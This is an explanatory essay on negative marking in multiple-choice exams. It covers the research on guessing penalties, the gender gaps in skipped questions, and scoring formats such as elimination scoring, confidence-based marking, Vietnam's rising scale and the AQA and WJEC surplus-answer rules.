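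The penalty may also have had little noise from guessing to remove. *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014), a Math with Bad Drawings blog post by a writer who had first opposed the change, reports that the typical student already answered 24 of every 25 questions. At that rate, a student would omit about 2.7 of the 67 questions in the old Critical Reading section. By the calculation that followed Lord's argument, blind guesses on those questions would add noise with a variance of 2.7/4, or a standard deviation of about 0.8 marks out of 67, which is the most that formula scoring could prevent for this student.

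The SAT has since moved from paper to computer, and the College Board now tells most students that guessing is better than leaving a question blank.

### Large exams that still deduct marks

Some of the best-known remaining penalties are in India, where the entrance tests NEET (UG) and JEE Main deducted marks for wrong answers in 2026. Frary thought formula scoring was worth considering for entrance tests, among other exams, if many candidates can't rule out even one option on many of the questions. But the NEET (UG) penalty is too small to deter the blind guesses that formula scoring is meant to prevent. The test also has 180 questions, well above the 80 or so at which number-right scoring became efficient in the simulations described by the Paris School of Economics.

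In Belgium, KU Leuven has used negative marking as its standard method, while Ghent University announced in 2013 that it was dropping negative marking for multiple-choice questions and preferred to raise the pass mark.

### Is the penalty worth keeping?

The best argument for a penalty is that it can prevent lucky passes, but it does so only if students leave questions blank instead of guessing. Suppose a medical school sets 100 true-or-false questions, and the pass mark is the score expected from a student who knows 50 answers and guesses the rest. That is 50 marks under right-minus-wrong scoring, or 75 without a penalty. A student who knows 40 answers and guesses the other 60 has about a 12% chance of passing under either method, because 75 right and 25 wrong answers give exactly 50 marks. Leaving those 60 questions blank would mean failing with 40 marks, so the student has little reason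 to do it.

Telling students to choose "don't know" when they are unsure can prevent an undeserved pass, but it can also fail a student who knows slightly more than they realise. Suppose another student is certain of 47 answers and, like the second-year students at Maastricht, would be right 54.5% of the time on the other 53. Answering those would earn an average of 53 × 0.09 = 4.8 marks, bringing the total to about 52, just above the pass mark. If the student follows the instruction and chooses "don't know" for all 53, they score 47 and fail.

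A second argument is that medical schools may want students to practise admitting ignorance, because a doctor who doesn't know the answer should often look it up or ask a colleague. The Maastricht results offer some support for this. Students who chose "don't know" were right only about 5 percentage points more often than chance, so their answer was fairly honest.

But a school can ask students to mark what they don't know without deducting anything for errors, and report this separately from the exam score. The usual deduction also sets a low standard for clinical confidence. The break-even point on a true-or-false question is only 50%, which would be a poor rule for deciding whether a drug is safe to prescribe. If the school increased the penalty to raise the break-even point to 90%, students who underestimated their own knowledge would lose far more marks by leaving questions blank.

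For most exams, the evidence favours number-right scoring, which counts correct answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones, with an appropriate pass mark and enough well-chosen questions. The exceptions are short or very difficult tests where many candidates would otherwise guess blindly. Even then, before adopting a penalty, the examiner should try it out and check whether candidates who skip questions could have answered them better than chance.

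## Who loses marks under negative marking for reasons other than knowledge?

Under negative marking, candidates lose marks by leaving blank the questions they could probably have answered. Suppose two candidates with identical knowledge sit a test of 50 five-option questions, with a quarter-mark penalty for each wrong answer. Each is certain of 30 answers and has no idea about 10 others, which both leave blank. On the remaining 10, each has narrowed the answer to two equally likely options, so each is 50% sure of whichever one they pick, far above the 20% at which answering breaks even.

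The bold candidate answers those 10 questions and gains an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 marks on each, for an expected total of 33.75. The cautious candidate omits them and scores 30. Omitting them gives very little protection, because the bold candidate scores below 30 only by getting fewer than 2 of the 10 right, which happens about 1% of the time.

Caution does help a candidate who is misinformed. Frary points out that someone who believes a false answer but is too timid to give it does better than an equally misinformed candidate who follows the instructions. If both candidates had believed a wrong option on all 10 questions, the bold one would have lost 2.5 marks and the cautious one none, despite their equal knowledge.

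### Three reasons for the same blank

The cautious candidate might have omitted those questions out of risk aversion, knowing the chance of being right was 50% but preferring a certain zero to a gamble. Another candidate might be willing to gamble but put the chance at 15% when it is really 50%. A third might judge the chance correctly and not mind the risk, but misunderstand the rules and think that guessing lowers scores on average.

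All three candidates would hand in the same answer sheet, so an examiner can't tell which explanation is right by counting omissions. The explanation matters because the remedies differ. Clearer instructions would help the candidate who misunderstood, and practice with feedback might help the one who underestimated their chances. But the risk-averse candidate has understood everything and would still omit the questions unless the examiner changed the scoring.

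Cross and Frary's candidates and the Maastricht students did better than chance on questions they had first declined to answer, and in 1980 Bliss reported the same for elementary-school pupils. These results show that candidates withheld useful knowledge, but they don't show why. To find out, a researcher also needs to know how confident the candidates were in those answers and whether they would accept a gamble with the same odds and stakes.

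### An experiment that measured risk and confidence separately

For *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) gave 406 young adults at a Harvard laboratory 20 four-option history questions from practice tests for the SAT subject exams and paid them according to their scores. Some participants lost a quarter of a point for a wrong answer and others lost nothing. Even with the penalty, a blind guess gained 1/16 of a point on average, so anyone who wanted the highest expected score should have answered every question.

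Participants then accepted or declined 20 gambles with stated odds and the same stakes as the questions. Finally, they saw the 20 questions again, had to answer all of them, and estimated their chance of being right on each. Baldiga designed the payments so that participants earned the most by giving honest estimates.

Without a penalty, all but one participant answered everything. With a penalty, women skipped more questions than men, both in a plain version of the test and in one that resembled a real SAT:

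| Version, with penalty | Skipped by men | Skipped by women | Men's gain when forced to answer | Women's gain when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.00 | 3.68 | 0.40 points | 1.07 points |
| SAT-style | 1.06 | 2.04 | 0.21 points | 0.36 points |

When participants had to answer the questions they had skipped, they got 39.1% of them right. They had therefore lost 0.391 − 0.609 × 0.25 = 0.239 points on average for each question they left blank. Seeing the questions a second time probably doesn't explain this gain, since scores did not rise on the second attempt in the groups that faced no penalty. Among participants who got the same number right when forced to answer, women had scored about 0.47 points (roughly a tenth of a standard deviation) lower than men on the original 20-question test.

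Women were 6.0 percentage points more likely than men to skip a question they were equally able to answer, and underconfidence explains almost none of this gap. Taking stated confidence into account reduced it only to 5.8 points. Participants skipped questions even though 20% confidence was enough to justify an answer, and they were too confident about the ones they skipped. Across the groups, they estimated their chance of being right on those questions at 54% to 62% on average, but they got only 39.1% right.

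Risk aversion explains more of the gap in skipping. On average, the riskiest gamble that men accepted had a 39% chance of winning, compared with 43% for women, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 6.0 to 3.9 points. In the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), risk preferences likewise explain less than half of the gap. Baldiga suggests that women may be more bothered by giving a wrong answer, and men by having skipped a question they could have got right, but she can't test this with her data.

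The gambles were also an imperfect substitute for exam questions, because people evidently treat a doubtful answer differently from a gamble with the same odds and stakes. About 65% of men and 80% of women declined a gamble with a 30% chance of winning, but both groups skipped fewer than half of the questions on which they felt about 30% sure.

### Do candidates understand the rule?

Baldiga explained the scoring to participants in writing, but she didn't test whether they had worked out that guessing would raise their expected score. Advice may affect how many questions people skip. Both sexes skipped far fewer in her SAT-style version, which she thinks may have reminded them of the SAT's printed advice to guess after ruling out an option.

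An examiner can isolate the effect of misunderstanding by changing the instructions but not the scoring. A public agency in Uruguay did this in an admission exam for a coding programme. The exam had no penalty for wrong answers, and the agency randomly gave some applicants versions that said so clearly and encouraged them to attempt every question. Women who received these versions omitted fewer questions and got more right. Risk aversion can't explain the omissions that the message prevented, because these applicants could not lose marks by answering.

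Better instructions may not be enough, though. Baldiga describes a 1991 study of Israeli high-school students in which Ben-Shakhar and Sinai found that girls skipped more questions than boys even when there was no penalty and the instructions told them to guess.

### Would it help to reward omissions instead?

*A better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, proposes giving SAT takers omission credit of a quarter of a point for each question they leave blank. Students who run out of time would no longer need to fill in the last bubbles at random.

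This would be fair to students who know nothing about the questions they omit. But a student who was 50% confident of an answer would lose a quarter of a point on average by leaving it blank. Iriberri and Rey-Biel tested how such credit affects omissions in a field experiment with about 10,000 maths tests, where omissions earned marks on half of the questions. Female participants omitted more questions than male participants even without the reward, and the gap widened when omissions earned marks. They concluded that a gender-neutral rule must give wrong answers and omissions the same mark.

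In a later survey, female participants reported less confidence and more risk aversion, and risk aversion was the main factor behind the gap. This agrees with Baldiga on risk but not on confidence. The survey measured perceived ability in maths as a whole, which is cruder than measuring confidence in a particular answer. Baldiga also chose history instead of maths because she expected it to seem more gender-neutral.

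It is less clear whether describing the same choice as a loss or a gain changes behaviour. According to Baldiga, Krawczyk found in 2011 that presenting a microeconomics test question as a chance to gain or a chance to lose did not affect how likely students were to answer it.

### What happened when Chile removed its penalty

Laboratory experiments have low stakes, so the best evidence on how penalties affect real applicants comes from Chile, where universities stopped deducting marks for wrong answers on the PSU, the national entrance exam. The Council of Rectors told candidates in *Single Public Admission System PSU Essays with curricular adjustments*, a notice about practice tests, that only correct answers would count from that December's exams.

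Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, used this change to compare results with and without the penalty. (Coffman ran the laboratory experiment under the name Baldiga.) With the penalty, women skipped considerably more questions than men, and removing it reduced that gap. Removing it also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high-performing candidates, for whom a few marks can decide a place on a competitive course.

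A before-and-after comparison can show that a penalty affects men and women differently, but not why. Candidates who were risk-averse, underconfident or had overestimated the deduction would all answer more questions once wrong answers no longer lost marks. Different people also sat the exam each year, so the comparison is valid only if nothing else changed that affected men and women differently.

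### Why the Turkish estimates are smaller

In *Hit or Miss?*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016) reached a more favourable view of penalties using data from Turkey's 2002 university entrance exam. The exam had five options per question and deducted a quarter mark for each wrong answer. The researchers had each candidate's total score in each subject but not their individual answers, so they had to infer who was skipping questions.

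The researchers looked for spikes in the distribution of scores. A candidate who answers all 45 questions in a section can only get scores that are 1.25 marks apart, the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Candidates who skip questions can get scores in between. The height of the spikes therefore indicates how many people answered everything. From this, the researchers estimated how sure each group needed to be before answering.

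The estimated threshold among 9,273 candidates on the social science track rose from about 21% for candidates with the lowest predicted scores to about 26% for the strongest men and 27% for the strongest women. Weak candidates may have been bolder because they had little to lose, since anyone below a minimum score could not apply to university. Women had significantly higher thresholds than men in every group except the weakest and the strongest.

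These differences had little effect on scores. The table shows the expected loss, in marks out of 45, for candidates who answer only above a given confidence:

| Share right if the candidate answers everything | Threshold of 25% | Threshold of 27.5% | Threshold of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 54% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 62% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The losses are small because test-takers are rarely between 20% and 27% confident in an answer, and each such answer is worth less than a tenth of a mark. In the researchers' simulation, removing the penalty raised women's share of the top 5% of scores only from 39.9% to 40.2%.

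The model attributes every threshold above 20% to risk aversion. It assumes that candidates correctly judge their chances of being right, so a candidate who was underconfident or misunderstood the penalty would look risk-averse too. This doesn't matter much for the size of the total loss, but it means that the Turkish data can't separate risk aversion from underconfidence or misunderstanding. The model also leaves out time pressure and assumes that all questions are equally difficult.

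The choice of subject may explain part of the contrast with Chile. Akyol and colleagues avoided maths and science because candidates in those subjects tend either to solve a problem or to have no idea, which makes their attitude to risk hard to estimate. But *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* (Saygin and Atwater, 2021) found that women on Turkey's quantitative track skipped significantly more questions than men, with no significant difference on other tracks. Within the quantitative track, the gap was larger in maths and on difficult questions, and it reversed in literature. The small effect in *Hit or Miss?* therefore may not apply to students competing for places in science and engineering.

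Researchers also disagree about how to measure the role of risk aversion. In 2012, Tannenbaum attributed up to 40% of the gender gap in SAT maths scores to risk aversion. He compared questions with different numbers of options, since fewer options meant a larger penalty. Akyol and colleagues call his paper flawed because it assumes that changing the number of options affects candidates of all abilities equally. They applied his method to simulated groups that differed only in ability, and it still detected a difference in risk aversion.

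### Studies in which women did not lose out

*Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (Funk and Perrone, 2016) reports a field experiment in a microeconomics exam with more than 500 undergraduates at a Spanish university. Each exam had one part with penalties and one without, and the researchers randomised which questions carried penalties. Women outperformed men on both parts, and by a wider margin on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. This design is stronger than a comparison between years because the same students faced both rules on the same day. However, it covers only one course at one university.

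*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* also found no significant gender difference on ordinary single-answer multiple-choice tests with negative marking. It contrasts this result with eight years of medical exams in which men did much better than women on true-or-false questions that allowed students to abstain.

WIA Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024) summarises a study in which men and women omitted similar numbers of questions overall, but women omitted more in the top half of the ability range and men omitted more in the bottom fifth. A comparison of all candidates might therefore miss a disadvantage for women that a selective university would see, which fits the results from Chile.

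Removing a penalty also leaves other features of the exam, such as its time limit, unchanged. *Do Time-Constraints Matter?* (Ozer, Krishna and Akyol, 2025) found that extra time in a multiple-choice exam helped men more than women, and attributes this to differences in how they use the time to recognise correct answers. Allowing more time might therefore widen the gender gap, even if it gave cautious candidates longer to decide whether to answer.

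### Should the penalty be larger?

Budescu and Bar-Hillel argued against formula scoring in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993). Under the formula, a candidate who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by omitting, so discouraging that candidate from guessing serves no purpose. They thought it very hard to write instructions that give good advice to candidates who misjudge their chances or have other goals. They preferred number-right scoring because the same advice, to answer everything, works for everyone.

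Akyol and colleagues report that Espinosa and Gardeazabal reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2010 by simulating candidates with different levels of knowledge and risk aversion. A relatively high penalty gave the highest correlation between knowledge and scores. It disadvantaged risk-averse candidates, but this effect was small compared with the guessing error it prevented, especially for high-ability students.

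The Turkish simulations gave a similar result. With a one-mark penalty, a 45-question section selected the top candidates about as well as a 70-question section with the usual quarter-mark penalty, and the gender balance changed little. In the 2022 version of *Hit or Miss?*, Akyol and colleagues again conclude that a higher penalty would make the exam more precise with minimal gender bias.

A larger penalty can reduce the marks lost through caution in some cases. With a full mark off for each wrong answer, the two candidates who were 50% sure of 10 questions would have the same expected score whether they answered or not. But the break-even point would rise only to 50%, so a candidate who answered only when at least 75% sure would still lose an expected 0.4 marks by omitting each question they were 70% sure of. Under the Turkish model's assumptions about risk, the gap between men's and women's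 thresholds would also widen. A man who needs to be 26.2% sure with a quarter-mark penalty would need to be about 64% sure with a one-mark penalty, while a woman who needs to be 27.4% sure would need to be about 67% sure.

The two sides differ mainly over how well candidates make decisions. Espinosa and Gardeazabal modelled candidates who make the best choice given their knowledge and attitude to risk. Budescu and Bar-Hillel doubted that real candidates could do this. They also wanted a rule that would work for people with different motives. A better correlation across all candidates doesn't guarantee this, because some individuals can still lose marks unfairly.

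Baldiga's results support Budescu and Bar-Hillel on the first point. Her participants estimated that they had a better than even chance on the questions they skipped, but they were right only 39.1% of the time. Under a one-mark penalty, someone who trusted those estimates and wanted the highest expected score would have answered and lost an average of 0.218 marks per question (0.609 − 0.391). Bold candidates would have lost marks through overconfidence, and cautious ones would still have missed marks on questions they knew fairly well.

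The case for larger penalties therefore rests on simulations that leave out a mistake real candidates make. Before adopting a larger penalty, an exam board should randomly assign quarter-mark and one-mark penalties in a real exam, record how confident candidates are in each answer, and check which set of scores better predicts their later grades.

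## How can a test accept several answers and charge for the wrong ones?

Under formula scoring, a candidate who can't decide between two options has to guess or leave the question blank. Some other formats let candidates name both for part of the mark. These are the multiple-choice formats closest to a written list, because candidates decide how many answers to give and lose marks for giving too many.

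### Striking out wrong options

In elimination scoring, which Coombs and colleagues described in 1956, candidates strike out the options they think are wrong. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of exam scoring methods, gives the usual payoffs for a question with k options. Candidates earn 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong option they strike out and lose a full mark for striking out the right answer.

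On a four-option question, each correct strike therefore earns a third of a mark. The last column of this table shows what the same candidate would average under formula scoring by guessing among the options they haven't rejected:

| State of knowledge | Options struck out | Elimination score | Formula scoring average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Three wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Torn between the right answer and one other | Two wrong | 2/3 | 1/3 |
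| Can reject only one wrong option | One wrong | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| No idea | None | 0 | 0 |
| Sure of a wrong option | The right answer and two wrong | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Torn between two wrong options | The right answer and one wrong | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| Rejects only the right answer | The right answer | −1 | −1/3 |

The two methods give the same score when a candidate chooses only one answer. Elimination scoring gives more credit for partial knowledge, but it deducts more marks from candidates who reject the right answer and remain undecided between others.

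Striking out an option that has probability r of being right changes the expected score by (1 − r)/(k − 1) − r, which is positive only when r is below 1/k. A blind strike therefore gains nothing on average. On a four-option question, a candidate should strike out only options that are less than 25% likely to be right. A candidate who has struck out two wrong options and is torn equally between the other two has 2/3 of a mark, and striking out one more would reduce the average to 1/3. They would need to be more than 75% sure of one option before striking out the other.

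If there were no penalty for striking out the right answer, a candidate could strike out every option and get full marks. *Check The Scoreboard* also describes a milder rule, under which striking out the right answer only reduces the score for that question to zero. But a candidate who strikes out two of four options at random then has a 50% chance of getting 2/3 of a mark. That averages 1/3, which is more than the 1/4 from a blind guess under number-right scoring.

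### How elimination scoring worked with students

*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* reports a trial in which 176 life-science students at Swansea University answered the same 25 five-option questions under both elimination scoring and formula scoring. First-year students averaged 48.3% under elimination scoring and 44.0% under formula scoring, while second-year students averaged 38.0% and 34.6%. The students knew the same amount in both formats, so an examiner who switched to elimination scoring would have to raise the pass mark to keep the same standard.

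Arnold and Arnold proposed a version that avoids this inflation. A candidate who strikes out x wrong options and no right one earns x/((k − x)(k − 1)), and anyone who strikes out the right answer loses 1/(k − 1). With four options (k = 4), one, two and three correct strikes earn 1/9, 1/3 and 1. These are the averages in the last column of the table, so candidates get for certain what they would have averaged by guessing. But this means honest answering no longer has a higher expected score than guessing, and a candidate who leans even slightly towards one of two remaining options has a higher expected score if they strike out the other.

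*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) tested this version in real exams with 683 medical students at KU Leuven. Each student took one exam with it and another with formula scoring. Average scores did not differ significantly after adjustment for grades, gender and exam date. At least 95% of students at each sitting used the new format to express doubt, on 15% to 19% of questions on average. The share of questions left blank was also about 5 percentage points lower than with formula scoring.

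The effect on the gender gap was less clear. In the first sitting of the gynaecology exam, women left 8.4 of 80 questions blank and men 6.6 under formula scoring, compared with 2.6 and 2.8 under elimination. In paediatrics, men left slightly more blank than women under formula scoring. The researchers gave the two formats to different year groups in each course, so results from one course alone can't separate the effect of the format from differences between the groups.

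Students in both studies generally preferred elimination scoring, but the alternative also penalised errors. *Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load* (Newton, Furby and colleagues, 2025) compared elimination scoring with ordinary questions that had no penalty. Among 63 science students, 78% preferred the ordinary questions. Participants rated the mental effort of elimination at 7.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.8 for choosing a single answer. A second group did elimination questions without a penalty and still rated the effort at 6.7, so most of the extra effort probably comes from judging every option.

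Elimination scoring may deter guessing better with practice. *Use of the Coombs Elimination Procedure in Classroom Tests* (Bradbard and Green, 1986) found that it seemed to reduce guessing in a statistics class and that the effect grew over the term, though the class had only 29 students.

### Marking every option that might be right

In subset selection, candidates mark every option that might be right instead of striking out those they think are wrong. Marking s of the k options gives the examiner the same information as striking out the other k − s, so the same scoring rule can apply. A candidate earns (k − s)/(k − 1) if the right answer is among the marked options and loses s/(k − 1) if it isn't. On the Leuven answer sheets, students did both tasks, filling in one row for options that could be right and another for those that could not.

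On a four-option question, marking the right answer and one other earns 2/3 of a mark, while marking two wrong options loses 2/3. Marking all four earns nothing. If the examiner only checked whether the right answer was among the marked options, marking all four would earn full marks.

*Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique* (2013) reports that some methods of crediting partial knowledge have improved reliability over number-right scoring, but describes most of these methods as convoluted, with considerable extra work for candidates or examiners.

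### Select all that apply

Other questions have more than one right answer. Take a three-mark question that asks candidates to tick the three true statements out of six. An examiner could score it in several ways:

- All-or-nothing scoring gives 3 marks for ticking exactly the three true statements and nothing for any other response.
- Credit per right tick gives 1 mark for each true statement ticked, which is count-only marking.
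- Credit per judgement gives half a mark for each true statement ticked and each false one left unticked.
- Credit with deductions gives 1 mark for each right tick and takes 1 away for each wrong tick.

WJEC, a Welsh exam board, has another rule for paper exams. Examiners give a mark for each right tick and take away a mark for each tick beyond the number asked for, but the score can't go below zero (*Understanding assessment instructions (rubric)*).

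| Statements ticked | All-or-nothing | Per right tick | Per judgement | With deductions | WJEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three true | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two true | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Two true, one false | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Three true, one false | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| All six | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

A candidate who ticks everything gets full marks with credit per right tick and half marks with credit per judgement. With deductions, the candidate gets zero in this example, but only because half of the statements are true. If four of the six were true, ticking everything would give four right ticks and two wrong ones, for a net 2 marks out of 4. The examiner can ensure that ticking everything always earns zero by making the total deduction equal to full marks and splitting it equally among the false statements, so that each of the two wrong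 ticks here loses 2 marks.

Under the WJEC rule, a surplus tick can't raise a score, because it earns at most one mark and always loses one. Suppose a candidate is sure of two statements and torn between two others for the third. Choosing one averages 2.5 marks, while ticking both guarantees only 2. Extra ticks don't help someone who knows nothing, either. If a question asks for t ticks among n options, ticking t at random averages t²/n marks, and ticking everything earns 2t − n (or zero, if that is negative), which is never more than t²/n. Three random ticks still average 1.5 marks, so the rule doesn't deter guesses within the limit. On a question that asks for two ticks, AQA gives 1 mark to a student who ticks three boxes, two of them correct, the same result as under the WJEC rule.

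All-or-nothing scoring also makes ticking everything worthless, but it gives no credit for partial knowledge. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, rescored past dental exams under different scoring rules. On questions that asked students to judge each of five or six statements true or false, students averaged 51% with all-or-nothing scoring, 86% with equal credit per statement, and 72% when each wrong judgement also lost as much credit as a right one earned. The pass mark at their university was 60%.

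Students had to judge every statement, so the score with deductions is always twice the score without them, minus 100%. The deduction therefore changed the average but not the ranking, as with formula scoring when nobody omits anything. For questions that stated the number of right options, the exam software stopped students from ticking too many, which makes a rule like WJEC's unnecessary.

### Vietnam's rising scale

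Vietnam's education ministry introduced another way to mark groups of true-or-false statements in its 2025 high-school graduation exam. Candidates judge four statements per question, and the marks for zero to four correct judgements are 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*). Wrong judgements do not lose marks directly, but getting one of the four wrong halves the mark from 1.00 to 0.50. With equal credit per statement, the mark would fall only to 0.75.

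Blind guessing has 16 equally likely results: 4 give one correct judgement, 6 give two, 4 give three and 1 gives all four. The average mark is (4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00)/16 = 0.306. Equal credit per statement would give an average of 0.5, so the rising scale removes nearly two fifths of the gain from blind guessing. Candidates still have no reason to leave a statement unanswered, since a wrong judgement loses no marks and another correct one always adds some.

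The scale also changes how much luck affects candidates who know some of the statements and guess the rest:

| Statements known | Equal credit: average | Equal credit: standard deviation | Vietnam: average | Vietnam: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

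A candidate who knows three statements gets either 0.5 or 1 mark, depending on a 50/50 guess. The scale doubles the effect of luck on this candidate but barely changes it for someone who knows nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues used the scale to mark eight language models on 21 official exams. The models scored between 0.020 and 0.159 marks less per question than they would have with equal credit. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of statements correctly and lost 0.042 marks per question. On the 2025 history exam, the scale moved it from the 90th to the 77th percentile of 481,293 human candidates.

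The mark depended on how the correct judgements were spread across questions, as well as on their total. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B got 11 of 16 statements right, spread over four questions as 3, 2, 3 and 3, and earned 1.75 marks. Giving the same sequence of four answers to every question also got 11 right, but spread as 2, 4, 1 and 4, which earned 2.35 marks. The scale here gave the higher mark to a response that ignored the questions, though an examiner might defend it as a reward for complete understanding.

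That response did well partly because the answer keys were predictable. The sequence "true, true, false, false" was correct for 14.5% of questions, compared with 6.25% under a balanced key. Giving that answer to every question would have beaten the average score from independent guessing on 18 of 20 exams. In mathematics, the first statement was true in all 96 questions the researchers checked. The ministry could remove this advantage by balancing its keys, without changing how it awards marks. The study doesn't show whether the scale ranks students more accurately than equal credit would, because the researchers had only the distribution of students' total marks.

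### Charging for overconfidence

Confidence-based marking accepts one answer per question, but candidates also state how sure they are. *Check The Scoreboard* gives the marking scheme from Gardner-Medwin's version, which has three confidence levels. A right answer earns 1 mark at low confidence, 2 at medium and 3 at high. A wrong answer loses nothing at low confidence, 2 marks at medium and 6 at high.

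If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

- low confidence: p
- medium confidence: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- high confidence: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

Medium beats low when 4p − 2 > p, which means p is above 2/3. High beats medium when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, which means p is above 4/5.

| Chance of being right | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
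| 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The penalty has to grow faster than the reward as confidence rises. If a wrong answer at high confidence lost only 3 marks, medium confidence would never be the best choice, and anyone more than 60% sure would do best to claim high confidence. Under the actual scheme, a blind guess at low confidence on a five-option question averages only 0.2 of the 3 marks available. Cautious candidates can answer everything at low confidence without risking a deduction, but they give up marks if they underrate what they know.

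Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, tested a more detailed method, in which students gave each option a probability. They used a logarithmic scoring rule, which gives students the highest expected score when they report their real beliefs. If the score were simply the probability placed on the right answer, students would do better by exaggerating. A student who believes "puppy" has a 60% chance of being right and "duck" 40% would average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by reporting those beliefs, but 0.6 by putting everything on "puppy".

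In one experiment, 507 psychology students answered questions on obscure topics, using fact sheets that let them rule out a set number of options. Stating probabilities for the options or ranking them from best to worst gave more reliable scores than marking answers right or wrong. Both methods were also more reliable in a later experiment with ordinary vocabulary questions. The students who stated probabilities needed four pages of instructions, but 32 others who tried these instructions beforehand averaged 7.6 out of 8 on questions about the method.

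These experiments support asking for more than one choice, but they don't show how students would cope with a 6-mark penalty. The risk is greatest for overconfident candidates. Someone who feels 85% sure but is right only 60% of the time would lose an average of 0.6 marks per question by claiming high confidence, but gain 0.6 by claiming low confidence.

*A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) found that high-ability examinees were better on average at judging what they knew, so they could benefit more from these methods. The methods therefore partly test self-assessment. The study also found that the best method varied with the content of the test.

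## How do list rules treat surplus answers?

A written question such as "Name two planets" lets candidates add a third or fourth answer, so examiners need a list rule for marking the surplus. AQA uses a cancelling rule, while OCR, Cambridge International and the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada use first-n rules. A candidate who writes "Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon" would get 0 marks from AQA, 1 under a first-n rule and 2 under count-only marking.

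### AQA's cancelling rule

AQA's *A-level Chemistry 7405/1 Paper 1 Inorganic and Physical Chemistry Mark scheme* (2025) applies the principle "right + wrong = wrong" when a student gives too many answers. This is exactly true for a one-mark question, where a right answer and a wrong one together earn nothing. The principle overstates the penalty on questions with more marks, because each wrong answer cancels only one right answer.

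We can write the rule as a formula. Let C be the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and n the number the question asked for, with one mark available for each:

- If C + W is at most n, the mark is C.
- If C + W is more than n, the mark is min(C, n) − W, or 0 if that is negative.

Here min(C, n) means the smaller of C and n. AQA illustrates its rule with a table for a question that requires two answers for 2 marks, and the formula reproduces every row:

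| Right answers | Wrong answers | AQA's mark | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | within the limit, so 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | within the limit, so 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1, so 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | within the limit, so 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 − 3 = −1, so 0 |

The table covers only two-answer questions, and n − W would fit the rows over the limit as well as min(C, n) − W does. The two formulas give different marks when a question asks for three answers. AQA (2017) supports min(C, n) − W in its report on the June 2017 A-level Biology exam, where it states that over the limit "each incorrect response negates one correct response".

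### Why a longer list never beats its first n answers

Suppose that a of a candidate's first n answers are right, so the other n − a are wrong. A candidate who stops there gets a marks. If they continue, the number of wrong answers can stay at n − a or rise, but it can't fall. And min(C, n) can't be larger than n. Therefore:

min(C, n) − W ≤ n − (n − a) = a

The floor at zero can't raise the mark above a either, because a is never negative. No mixture of right and wrong surplus answers can therefore bring the mark above a, so the expected score can't exceed a either. A candidate who has named two planets gains nothing by adding a third, whether they are 99% or 5% sure of it.

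The proof compares the whole list with its first n answers. It doesn't rule out a late answer that partly repairs the damage done by an earlier surplus one. To see this, take a question from WJEC's guidance that asks for three prime numbers between 1 and 10. When a written question has only a few possible answers, WJEC deducts a mark for each surplus one, as it does for surplus ticks. The mark is then C − (C + W − n), which simplifies to n − W, again with a floor at zero. This matches AQA's rule on two-answer questions, but not always on three-answer ones:

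| Answers given | WJEC's rule | AQA formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3 |

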